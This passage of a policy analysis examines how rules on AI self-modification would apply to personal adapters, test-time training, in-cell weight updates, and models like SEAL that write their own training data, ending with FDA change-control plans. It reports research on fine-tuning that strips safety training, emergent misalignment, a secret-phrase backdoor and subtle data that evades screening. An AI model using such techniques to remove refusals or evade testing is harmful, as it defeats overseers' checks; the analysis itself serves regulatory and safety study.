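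Combining adapters can raise performance even without merging them. Mind Lab trained many adapters on the same mathematics problems, varying only the order and selection of the data, and had the resulting models vote on each answer to a competition exam. A single model scored 36.4% on average, and 198 voting together scored 48.7%. One model voting repeatedly scored at most 43.8%, so more than half of the gain did not require extra adapters. A capability-gain test that examined adapters one at a time would still not detect any of the gain.

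### Does small mean safe?

The small size of adapters is the weakest argument for exempting them. An adapter doesn't need to contain a new ability if it can bring out one the base model already has. Mind Lab's rank-32 adapter raised a 235-billion-parameter model's average score on simulated household tasks from 0.646 to 0.845. A small change might weaken a model's safety training just as easily.

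*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) tested models on 330 harmful instructions before and after further training, using GPT-4 to rate the answers. The table shows the share of answers given the worst rating.

| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama-2, 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
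| GPT-3.5 Turbo, a common dataset of harmless instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2, the same harmless dataset | 0.3% | 16.1% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. These Llama-2 experiments trained all the weights, and OpenAI controlled the training method for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are better evidence about small datasets than about small adapters. Both models are also old. But the results rule out defending personal adapters on the grounds that a single user's history is too short to do damage. Even the shortest average history in Tan and colleagues' experiments was more than five times as long as the set of ten harmful examples.

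Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad misbehaviour, provides more direct evidence about adapters. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Others then produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which would have just 8,192 numbers in the example layer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the phenomenon is, uses this setup to train a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice. The setup multiplies the adapter's contribution by 256, so an adapter with few numbers can still have a strong effect.

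In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across test questions. They tried different training schedules, but no run that learned the narrow task well stayed better aligned than others that learned it equally well. The original model's internal activity helped predict which questions would get worse answers after training, which might help a company decide what to test. The datasets were deliberately bad, so it is unclear how often an ordinary person's history would have the same effect. An adapter trained on a reckless trader's messages might be at some risk.

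Confining an adapter to one user is a useful protection against accidents like these, but a much weaker one against deliberate misuse. Someone who trains an adapter to remove a model's refusals wants the harmful answers and may use them to harm other people.

### Conditions for an exemption

A safe harbour for personal adapters would be defensible if its main conditions were that the adapters be separate, removable and tested, though each condition has a drawback.

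| Subject | Condition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A cap on the strength of *BA* relative to *W*, as well as on rank | Weaker personalisation, with no known cap that guarantees safety |
| Data | Only the user's own records, after screening | Less privacy |
| Sharing | A full assessment of anything trained on several users' data | Slower releases, or worse results for users with short histories |
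| Merging | A new assessment of any merged model before release | Slightly more computing for companies that keep adapters separate |
| Testing | Tests of the adapted model as well as the base | A very large number of models to test |

The merging condition is the easiest for companies to meet, because those that serve many users already have good reason to keep adapters separate. It would also close the most serious loophole, as long as a merged model lost the exemption even if each of its adapters had qualified.

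Screening the data is harder. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a GPT-4 judge flagged all 100 openly harmful training examples, but none of the tools they tried flagged any of ten subtler ones. Training on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Training on the harmless dataset raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and mixing in safety examples reduced the increase but still left the rate at about 20%. Screening also requires a person or program to inspect private records, and privacy was one of Tan and colleagues' main reasons for giving users their own adapters.

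The data condition could also exclude the model's own answers as a training signal. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes adapters that restore a person's writing style to text edited by AI. Their training signal comes only from words the user wrote. Kongsilp's adapters learned from the model's own attempts at shopping, so they wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

Testing every adapter would be expensive. A company with an adapter for each of its 10 million users would need 3.3 billion answers to test them all once on Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions, and would have to repeat the tests whenever the adapters changed. A random sample of 300 adapters would need only 99,000 answers. If 1% of all adapters were faulty, affecting 100,000 people, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty adapter. But it would almost certainly miss a fault that affected only ten people.

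Tests are also less reliable when someone wants to evade them. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2% of the harmful instructions, but to 63.3% when they added a secret phrase. A company would therefore need to monitor answers while the model is in use. It might have to build some of the safeguards itself, since none of the 62 multi-adapter serving systems Kliukovkin reviewed addresses whether to accept an untrusted adapter.

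Samsung's design could greatly reduce the amount of testing. The company would submit the shared components for a full assessment once, and only the eight numbers for each user would fall under the exemption. Trying three values of each number in every combination would mean testing 6,561 versions, far fewer than 10 million. The tests would also have to cover how a user's history and current question determine which shared components the system applies, because much of the personalisation happens in that selection.

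## Models whose parameters change while they answer

Training normally happens apart from answering, so an inspector can check that a base model is frozen by comparing two files of its weights. Some newer language models don't separate training from answering. They change some of their internal numbers with every passage they read, and usually discard the changes when the text ends. Researchers disagree on whether those numbers are weights, so a ban that applies whenever "the weights changed" would be unreliable.

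### From fast weights to test-time training

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) traces the idea to work in the 1980s on "fast" weights, which change quickly in response to the most relevant data. "Slow" weights come from ordinary training on all the data. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber described fast weights as a memory that a slow network could write to while it read.

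Interest in these models has revived because transformers need a lot of computation to process long inputs. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, computes a key, a value and a query for each token. It stores the keys and values, compares each new query with all the stored keys, and retrieves mostly the values whose keys match best. The number of stored keys grows with the text, so each token takes more computation than the one before. A memory of fixed size would avoid this, but it would have to compress what the model has read.

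Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced the list with a small model that learns to predict each value from its key. In the simplest case this model is a single weight, *W*. After each token, the layer takes a gradient step to reduce the loss ½(*W* × key − value)²:

new W = W − step size × (W × key − value) × key

Suppose *W* is 0, the key is 1, the value is 2 and the step size is 0.5. The gradient is (0 × 1 − 2) × 1 = −2, so *W* becomes 0 − 0.5 × (−2) = 1. The layer multiplies a query by *W*, so a query of 1 now returns 1, half the stored value. If the layer processed the same key and value again, *W* would rise to 1.5.

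Training before release sets everything except *W*, including the weights that compute the keys, values and queries. *W* starts from the same value for each new text. It is the weight of a small model and gradient descent changes it, but Sun and colleagues call it "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". MIRI's draft treaty defines training as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, so whether *W* is called a parameter could decide whether every conversation counts as a training run.

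In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, predictions kept improving as texts grew to 32,000 tokens, while predictions from Mamba, a rival design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000.

### One computation, two descriptions

In one case, this kind of learning is exactly the same calculation as a form of attention. Suppose *W* starts at 0 and the layer takes one gradient step over the whole input, instead of a step for each token. Every token's gradient is then −value × key, which gives:

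W = step size × sum of (value × key)

output = W × query = step size × sum of (value × key × query)

Apart from the step size, this is unnormalised linear attention, which multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query and adds the results. Standard attention also rescales the matches so that they sum to one.

For example, take two tokens with keys 1 and 3, values 2 and 1, and a step size of 0.5. A program that learns would calculate *W* = 0.5 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 3) = 2.5, and a query of 2 would return 2.5 × 2 = 5. A program that only reads would keep the keys and values in a list. It would multiply the query by each key to get match strengths of 2 and 6, use these to weight the values, and multiply the sum by the step size, which gives 0.5 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 6) = 5 again.

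Users could not tell the two programs apart, but an inspector would find a changed weight in one and a list of past inputs in the other. Engineers can choose between such versions for speed. Sun and colleagues' fast version processes 16 tokens at a time and skips the intermediate values of *W* within each batch. It produces the same output as the step-by-step version and trains more than five times as fast. A rule that counted every change to *W* would therefore include some values that the computer never calculated.

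Sun and colleagues also prove that standard attention is equivalent to a learner that keeps all its examples and averages the most relevant ones. If an inspector counts every mathematical equivalent of learning as learning, nearly every chatbot learns during a conversation.

The match with linear attention is exact only under certain conditions, such as a single step from zero. When the layer updated *W* every 16 tokens, so that later gradients depended on earlier changes, a small model's perplexity improved from 14.05 to 12.35. This looks more like real learning, but Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, show how to rewrite many layers that are more elaborate as linear attention too. They also trained models with the sign of the update reversed, so each step made the memory worse at predicting values from keys. Perplexity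 still improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. They conclude that these layers mix information from the text rather than memorising it.

However, their rewriting doesn't remove every changing weight. If the small model has several layers, the query still passes through early layers that the update has altered. The equivalence is a good reason not to treat every such update as self-modification, but it doesn't show that all test-time training is just reading.

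### Titans and Hope

Google researchers gave the memory a way to decide what to keep. In *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), a token that the memory predicts badly produces a large gradient, which the researchers treat as a measure of surprise. Some surprise carries over to the tokens that follow, and old contents fade:

surprise = carry-over rate × previous surprise − step size × gradient

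new memory = (1 − forgetting rate) × old memory + surprise

The model calculates the carry-over rate, step size and forgetting rate from the text, so it partly controls how it learns, within a formula that people wrote. Other weights, which hold knowledge about the task, stay fixed during use. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the design could handle inputs of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and unclear design choices made the original results hard to reproduce.

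In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no clear boundary between training and use. They describe a model as a set of components that learn at different speeds, with pretraining as the slowest level and attention as the fastest. Their model, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at several speeds in between.

Hope also includes a version of Titans that generates its own targets. In the example with a key of 1 and a value of 2, each part of the memory would first turn the 2 into its own target, then learn to predict that target. The step size and forgetting rate come from components that also learn. A training-signal test would plausibly cover this, since the model generates the targets from text the user supplies. The form of the update stays fixed, so *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* would still class this as "partial self-modification".

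The results below come from *Nested Learning* and are all percentages, with higher scores better.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on language and common-sense tasks | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Finding a number hidden in 16,000 tokens | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Finding the right line among several in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

Compressing a text into weights seems to preserve its general content better than its details. Hope's self-modification does appear to help, since average reasoning accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.1% when the researchers removed the inner learning from the component that computes values.

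### Training on the question and the answer

In Tandon and colleagues' method, the model continues ordinary next-word training on whatever the user gives it, so its updates don't need keys and values. After roughly every 1,000 tokens, it updates some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. A prompt of 128,000 tokens therefore leads to about 128 updates before the model starts its answer. The updated layers also contain fixed weights that protect what the model learned in pretraining.

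With 3 billion weights, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at recalling details. In the longest texts, it found a hidden number 5% of the time, compared with 86% for the transformer. Training on short texts took 3.4 times as long.

The model also trains on its own answers. After writing about 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on them and continues with the new weights. The training signal for that step comes entirely from its own text, so this is one of the clearest cases for a training-signal test. Tandon and colleagues checked the effect only lightly, by having another language model score the text and by reading about 20 samples themselves. They suggest that future models could also train on filtered or rephrased versions of what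 they have read.

Successors in 2026 make the difference between memory and weights even less clear. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reuses a matrix that most language models already have in each block of layers, rather than adding a separate memory. The model updates this matrix while reading. After some extra training, this improved a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's performance on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. It is harder to call the updated weights a mere hidden state, because they start out as ordinary pretrained weights.

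*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a method that instead writes the model's internal representation of the next token into a small set of fast weights. *Select-TTT* (2026) extends Feng and colleagues' method by making its updates selective, depending on the query. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies Hope's self-modifying component to images. Unrestricted updates made the model unstable, so its designers had to control the step size.

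Titans, Hope and the end-to-end method are research models, and the evidence that deployed products use anything similar is indirect. According to Liu, Elflein and colleagues, many recent designs use variants of a layer called DeltaNet, which is equivalent to test-time training with a one-layer memory. Tandon and colleagues note that one variant has been tested at large scale in a language model called Kimi Linear. A literal ban on changing weights might therefore already apply to some large models whose developers think of the layer as a more efficient kind of attention.

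### New weights behind an unchanged file

A model can also change permanently while its released file stays the same. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rounding in compressed models to do this. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and each block of weights shares a scale. Many exact values round to the same code. If the available values near a weight are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, anything between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1.

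Their method, CellFill, trains the weight's position inside that interval:

weight in use = stored value + room × tanh(z)

The room is the distance to the nearer edge minus 1% of the interval's width, which is 0.049 here. Training can change *z* freely, but tanh(*z*) always lies between −1 and 1, which keeps the weight inside the interval. If tanh(*z*) is 0.6, the weight in use is 0.1294, which still rounds to 0.1. The operator keeps the update in a separate file, much like an adapter, and can remove it to restore the released model. For a model with 27 billion weights, the original codes took up 12.2 gigabytes and the update took up at most 0.4.

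In tests on published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method added 83–99% of a set of real facts. Updated models answered 78–88% of the questions about obscure subjects that the released model couldn't answer. The researchers also taught an 8-billion-weight model six sets of facts in sequence, mixing in older material each time. In two runs, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. After every set, all 6.9 billion weights that the method constrained still rounded to their stored codes. But learning got harder, and in one run recall of newly taught facts fell from 76% for the first set to 38% for the last.

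Each update uses up some of the room, so the operator eventually has to round the current weights again and issue a new file. This happened twice in the sequence of six sets, and each time about a third of the codes changed. Liu, Lu and colleagues leave open whether this cycle can repeat without limit, which is the last of the eight steps in their argument. In one sequence of nine renewals, the block scales grew by a third and had not levelled off. Each renewal also lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks by an average of 0.8 points.

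Even between renewals, the file provides little information about the model in use. In one sequence, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8.2 points after the first set of facts was added, before any new file existed. Liu, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the released model don't carry over to the updated one, which is a problem for any scheme that certifies fixed versions. The researchers chose the facts and a training program added them, although the paper's subtitle refers to models that "update their own weights". The paper mentions self-directed updates only as a future possibility.

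### Lasting improvement with frozen weights

By contrast, Tablan and colleagues' customer-service agent keeps what it learns even though its model's weights never change. When given corrections after its failures, the version based on Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory.

Other models can use the lessons too. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points when it could read the lessons that Claude Sonnet 5 had stored, and Sonnet's rose by 6.6 points when it could read Mistral's. No person reviewed the lessons in these experiments. Software rejected poor ones, merged duplicates and could derive new lessons from groups of related ones. A test based on weight changes would not cover these stored lessons, but it might cover a test-time training layer whose *W* went from 0 to 1 and back within a minute.

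### Which changes should count?

A legislator could try to fix the weight-change test by counting only changes that last beyond a session, that several users share, or that appear in the released file. These conditions distinguish some of the systems from one another.

| System | Does the change last? | Do users share it? | Does the released file change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training layer | No | No | No |
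| In-cell update | Yes | If the operator gives them all the same update | Only at a renewal |
| Tablan and colleagues' agent | Yes, as text | They can, as text | No |
| Cursor's Composer | Yes | Yes | Yes, with each new checkpoint |

Persistence, meaning that changes last beyond the session, is the most useful of these conditions. It avoids the puzzle about linear attention, because the changed weight and the list of inputs both disappear when the session ends. It also matters for safety testing. If every session starts from the same weights, testers can reproduce a problem by giving the model the same input and fixing any random choices. Their tests then cover the way the model updates itself as well as its starting weights. If changes carry over, the model's behaviour also depends on earlier sessions that the testers may never see.

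But a session can be very long. An agent that updated its weights every 1,000 tokens would make 10,000 updates in a session of 10 million tokens. Cursor's five-hour loop would need nearly six years to make as many, although each of its updates uses far more data. A rule that counted only changes after the session would miss all 10,000. Operators might also have a good reason to avoid resets. Tandon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's control model improved much more when the researchers didn't reset it.

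A maximum session length would reduce this problem. But an agent could write down what it had learned before each reset and read its notes afterwards, much as Tablan and colleagues' agent does. The agent would then keep much of its improvement even though its weights had returned to their starting values.

A prohibition could cover only weight changes that users share. Tandon and colleagues contrast a chatbot that learns from the internet every hour, and is the same for everyone, with a model that learns from one person's experience. A prohibition limited to shared changes would restrict only the chatbot. That limit would make sense if the main concern were a bad update reaching millions of people, as with GPT-4o. But a laboratory might let an internal copy of its most capable model keep learning while the copy did AI research. If that copy had a single user, it would be exempt, while a spam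 filter shared by thousands of people would be restricted.

A rule that covers only changes to the released file would miss in-cell learning, which changes what a model knows without changing its file. A regulator could also require the operator to submit the separate update. That would work for CellFill, but not for Feng and colleagues' method, whose updated matrices can exist only in the computer's working memory. And a company that runs its model on its own servers may never release a file.

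A better rule might cover any information that a system keeps between sessions and that changes how it behaves, whether the system stores it as weights or text. That rule would cover in-cell updates and stored lessons but not linear attention. It would also cover a chatbot's note of a user's name, so it would still need some measure of how much the stored information changes what the system can do. The rule would need a limit on session length too.

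## Models that write their own training data

In test-time training, a model's weights change by a formula that people fixed in advance. A model comes closer to modifying itself, in the ordinary sense, when it writes the material that a training program uses to change its weights. The best-known example is SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), which MIT researchers introduced in 2025. Later systems apply similar ideas to experience from deployment. Systems that do this are hard cases for the training-signal test because a model can contribute to its own training in several different ways.

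### SEAL's two loops

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) compares its method to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of the passage's implications. A training program fine-tunes an adapter on this text. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

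The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several for each passage, and the program applies each one to a separate copy of the model and tests the copies. Suppose the original model can answer two of five questions, and three self-edits produce copies that answer two, three and four respectively. The program discards the first two self-edits and trains the original model to write more text like the third. It also discards accurate summaries that are hard to learn from.

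The researchers tested this on a model with 7 billion weights, using short passages from Wikipedia. The outer loop ran for two rounds, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage.

| Training material | Questions answered correctly without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
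| The passage and the model's implications, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing. Rewriting it helped, and the outer loop added another 7.3 points.

A second experiment used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. A model with 1 billion weights chose training settings instead of writing text. It selected which rotated or flipped copies of the examples to train on, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. On eight test puzzles with five attempts each, its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before the outer loop. The model solved none when it only saw the examples in its prompt. A configuration designed by people solved all eight, but the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. Neither experiment gave the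 model control over both the text and the settings.

Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the program has to train and test a whole model. A round of 250 would take two to three hours if the program ran them one at a time. The updates also interfere with one another. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for a series of passages, accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. In a later test by Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), reported in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, a model using SEAL's method answered 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages after 100 passages, while the same model with no extra training answered 28.2%. Zweiger said in MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off".

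### Choosing how to learn

SEAL's researchers wrote the instruction that tells the model what kind of notes to make. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), Cheong, Cong and colleagues let a model with 8 billion weights write that instruction and choose its own training settings. In the more successful version, the model could see a record of the best and worst earlier instructions. It first chose a learning rate that was far too high, and accuracy was 4.4%. Accuracy rose to 45.1% after two rounds of training, then fell to 36.5% as the model's instructions became nearly identical. With a human-written instruction to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, accuracy started at 50.3% and fell to 40.7% as the model kept training on its own text.

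Wang and colleagues instead let the model choose which of its 28 layers to update. They rewarded it for learning each new passage and penalised it for forgetting old ones. After 100 passages, it correctly answered 20.5% of questions about earlier ones, far more than with SEAL's method but fewer than the untrained model. Always updating the last ten layers gave 20.1%, so the model's choices barely affected how much it retained. They did help it learn new passages. Its accuracy immediately after an update was 35.4%, compared with 28.8% for the fixed rule.

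In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) try to prevent forgetting by adding capacity to the model. During a "sleep" phase, a program transfers recent knowledge into newly activated weights and freezes the older ones. The model then writes "dreams", practice texts that earn a reward if training on them improves a copy of the model. The paper describes this as self-improvement "without human supervision", but the reward still requires an externally supplied way to measure success at some task.

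So far, models' choices about how to learn haven't clearly beaten good human choices. But these models are small, and Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's creators, told VentureBeat that larger ones are better at writing useful self-edits. When YouTube's Gemini agents redesign another model's training, the results are already better than those of most manual launches.

### Lessons from deployment

SEAL's outer loop needs questions with known answers, which a deployed model rarely has. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye et al., 2026) describes a method from Microsoft that needs neither answers nor rewards. The deployed model attempts tasks, and the operator records its actions and the text it received in response. The same model reads these records and writes general lessons. A training program then uses two copies of the model, a teacher with the lessons in its prompt and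 a student without them. It adjusts the student's weights until the student responds as the teacher would. The operator then deploys the student, collects new records, and repeats the process.

One test was Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a small grid without falling into holes. The researchers removed the rules, so the model had to discover that "H" marked a hole. Suppose the student would step onto an H half the time, but the teacher, which has read a lesson about holes, would do so only 10% of the time. The program measures their disagreement as:

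0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51

Training lowers this number, which reaches zero when the student, like the teacher, steps onto the H only 10% of the time. The student then acts on the lesson without having it in its prompt. Nobody scores the move, because training uses the teacher's probabilities instead of a score.

In Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion weights began with a success rate of 7.3%. Putting the lessons in its prompt raised this to 23.8%, and training them into its weights raised it to 31.1%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the same two steps raised a 4-billion-weight model's success rate from 7.5% to 18.2% and then to 21.4% in the first round. A second round brought further gains on Frozen Lake for all three model sizes the researchers tried. By the third round, the smallest model's responses were about 30% shorter than at the start.

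Training on the lessons worked better than training on the raw records, which left the Sokoban score at 7.8%. The model also did better with lessons it wrote itself. On Frozen Lake, lessons from a larger model produced a success rate of only 22.7%, perhaps because they described strategies that the smaller model couldn't carry out.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a similar loop on six text games, with four attempts at each game per cycle. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 over five cycles. Each cycle cleared the previous notes, so earlier gains could carry over only through the weights.

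An agent could keep its lessons as text instead, as Tablan and colleagues' customer-service agent does. But *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) points out that relevant lessons become harder to find as the store grows, and that mismatched ones can interfere with the model's behaviour. Training, however, can also put wrong lessons into the weights. The games make this less likely because they report the result of every move. Kongsilp's shopping models, which had to judge their own success, lost most of what they had learned.

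### Five contributions to training

A model can write answers that something else scores, score answers itself, write text specifically for training, choose what to learn, or decide to release the result. The systems below combine these roles in different ways.

| System | Answers | Scores | Training text | What to learn | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with an answer key | Model | Answer key | None beyond the answers | Developers | Developers |
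| Cursor's Composer | Model | Users, through a rule that developers wrote | None beyond the answers | Users' requests and developers' rules | Developers, or a pass mark they set |
| Training on AI feedback | Model | The same model or another | None beyond the answers | Developers | Developers |
| SEAL | Model | Questions with known answers | Model | Researchers pick the passages and the model picks what to draw from them | Researchers |
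| Online Experiential Learning | Model | A copy of the model that has read the lessons | Model, as lessons | Mostly the model | A fixed schedule |
| Kongsilp's self-judging models | Model | Model | None beyond the answers | Model | A fixed schedule |

The contributions are ordered roughly from least to most control over training, but systems don't acquire them in that order. SEAL writes its own training text but gets its scores from outside, while a model that trains on its own feedback supplies the scores but not the text. A training-signal test based only on whether the signal comes from the system's "own outputs" would give the same result for every row.

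A ban on any use of a model's outputs would cover all six. It would stop developers from using an ordinary method of improving a model's reasoning, in which the model attempts mathematics problems and the developer checks the attempts against an answer key and trains on the correct ones. The ban would also cover training on AI feedback and using model-written text to prevent forgetting.

But a company could get around such a ban by using another company's model. GPT-4.1's notes were almost as useful to SEAL's small model as the notes it wrote itself, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a separate teacher model could write the self-edits. Because of the word "own", the ban would not cover an update with nearly the same effect. ControlAI's rule against AI improving other AI would cover it, but would miss a model that works on itself if that doesn't count as improving another.

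At the other extreme, a ban could apply only when the model decides to release its own new version. The last column of the table contains no such case, and almost nothing now in service would qualify. Cursor's model doesn't choose the pass mark for its own releases. YouTube's agents come closest, but they send versions of a different model to live tests. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a prototype that updates weights behind an ordinary chat interface, which a developer can add to an agent by changing one line of code. If such services became common, updates could reach users without anyone deciding to release them, and this ban wouldn't cover those updates because the model wouldn't have decided to release them either.

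The intermediate bans also produce odd results. A ban on models that supply their own scores would cover Kongsilp's models but exempt SEAL, even though SEAL is closer to what most people would call self-modification. A ban on models that write special training text would cover SEAL but exempt the self-judging shopping models. Lawmakers could prohibit particular combinations of contributions, but they would first need to decide what harm each might cause.

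### What outside scores prevent

The training-signal test is important because it tracks whether anything outside the model can correct it. A model that supplies only answers can't change what counts as a good one. Zweiger and colleagues make a related argument that methods in which a model judges itself are fundamentally limited by its ability to judge, and that learning from external data is more powerful.

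Some of these methods reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question 15 times and is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 79% of the time, so training usually makes correct answers more common. On a question where it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 79% of the time, so training usually makes wrong answers more common, whereas an answer key would reward the correct answer in either case.

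Outside scores protect less than this suggests. Cheong and colleagues scored every self-edit with questions from outside the model, but accuracy declined as the instructions became more alike, because the scores could only select from what the model had proposed. SEAL also needs its questions only during the outer loop. Once that training is over, the model can write notes on a new passage and a program can train the model on them without any test. A regulator who examined SEAL during development would find outside scores, but its updates after deployment might have none.

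### Large gains with outside scores

A more serious objection to relying on outside scores is that they can make a loop much more powerful. Automatic checking lets a model learn from rare successes. If a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, 64 attempts have about a 96% chance of including at least one correct solution. The checker finds it, training makes similar solutions more likely, and the model can then try harder problems. Developers can repeat this very quickly wherever a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming.

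*Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that one method roughly doubled a model's performance on new tasks without a stronger model to teach it. Such a method can train the model on its own successful attempts. SEAL's large gain on puzzles also came from a loop with outside scores, whereas the self-judging shopping models got worse. A ban that exempted any loop with outside scores would leave out many of the systems most likely to improve quickly, which is a problem if the ban is meant to address AI that speeds up its own development.

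It is also becoming harder to tell whether a score comes from outside the model. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their method that needed no questions during training. It rewarded updates that improved the model's predictions of new text without worsening its predictions of earlier text. These scores were based on the model's own probabilities, although the documents came from outside. On 40 long documents, the updated model answered 42.3% of questions correctly without the text, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the whole document in its prompt. Zweiger and colleagues propose that future models write their own test questions while they can still see the passage.

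A flawed checker does the most harm on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 2% of attempts, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, it would accept 200 correct solutions and 98 wrong ones, so about a third of the solutions used for training would be wrong. The share could be higher if the model or a closely related model wrote the checker, because both might make the same mistakes. An inspector applying the training-signal test would therefore need to find out who wrote the checks as well as who wrote the answers.

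## Existing rules in medicine, aviation and the EU

Medical and aviation regulators have addressed software that learns in service without first deciding whether such learning counts as self-modification. Their main concern is whether the evidence that made a product acceptable still applies after the product changes. The US medical regulator lets manufacturers get approval for future changes in advance, while Europe's aviation regulator has proposed excluding learning during operation. The EU's AI Act allows advance approval of planned changes and requires a new assessment after large unplanned ones.

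### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before companies can sell them. In a 2019 discussion paper, it distinguished "locked" algorithms from "adaptive" ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan could get a different result a month later.

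These definitions classify a system by its behaviour, regardless of whether its weights change. Tablan and colleagues' customer-service agent uses a frozen model but would count as adaptive because its stored lessons change its answers. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random isn't strictly locked, even if its developer never changes it again.

A manufacturer that significantly changes a device ordinarily has to make a new submission, which would be impractical for a model that learns every month. The 2019 paper therefore described a way to review changes in advance. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022, as FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) explains. The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and the latest version in August 2025.

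To use this route, a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the guidance is nonbinding, but that a change needs a new submission if it isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's criteria.

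The guidance allows automatic updates. A plan must specify whether software or a person will install each change, how often updates may occur, and whether every device will get the same version. Healthcare Dive reported that, under the 2024 version of the guidance, changes could depend on the characteristics of a hospital or even an individual patient. The label should tell users that the device has such a plan and that its performance may change. In terms of the Beijing red line, people approve the whole process at the start and are not required to approve each checkpoint.

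### A diagnostic model with monthly updates

Suppose a company sells software that checks retinal photographs of adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. The authorised version detects 90% of cases. The company wants to retrain it monthly on new photographs from hospitals, and its plan might contain the following.

| Part of the plan | What the company would state |
|---|---|
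| Intended changes | Monthly retraining to find more cases or raise fewer false alarms, and support for two more camera models, which the plan names |
| Data | Which hospitals supply photographs, who labels them, and how the company keeps test patients out of the training data |
| Retraining | The training method, and which settings engineers may vary |
| Testing | The test photographs, and the lowest detection rate and highest false-alarm rate at which a version may go into service |
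| Installation | One version for all hospitals, an engineer's check before release, a notice to users, and conditions for returning to the previous version |
| Effects | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together |

The company must set its pass marks before it sees the results. StarFish Medical, a medical device designer, calls this protocol central to the plan and warns that the FDA is unlikely to authorise changes described without clear boundaries.

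Setting a good pass mark requires calculating how much test results can vary by chance. With 400 photographs of diseased eyes, chance can move a 90% detection rate by about three points in either direction. Measuring the rate to within one point takes about 3,500 photographs. Small monthly losses could also add up, as they could with Cursor's updates. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the assessment of effects covers both individual and cumulative changes, which is a good reason to keep comparing new versions with the one the FDA originally authorised.

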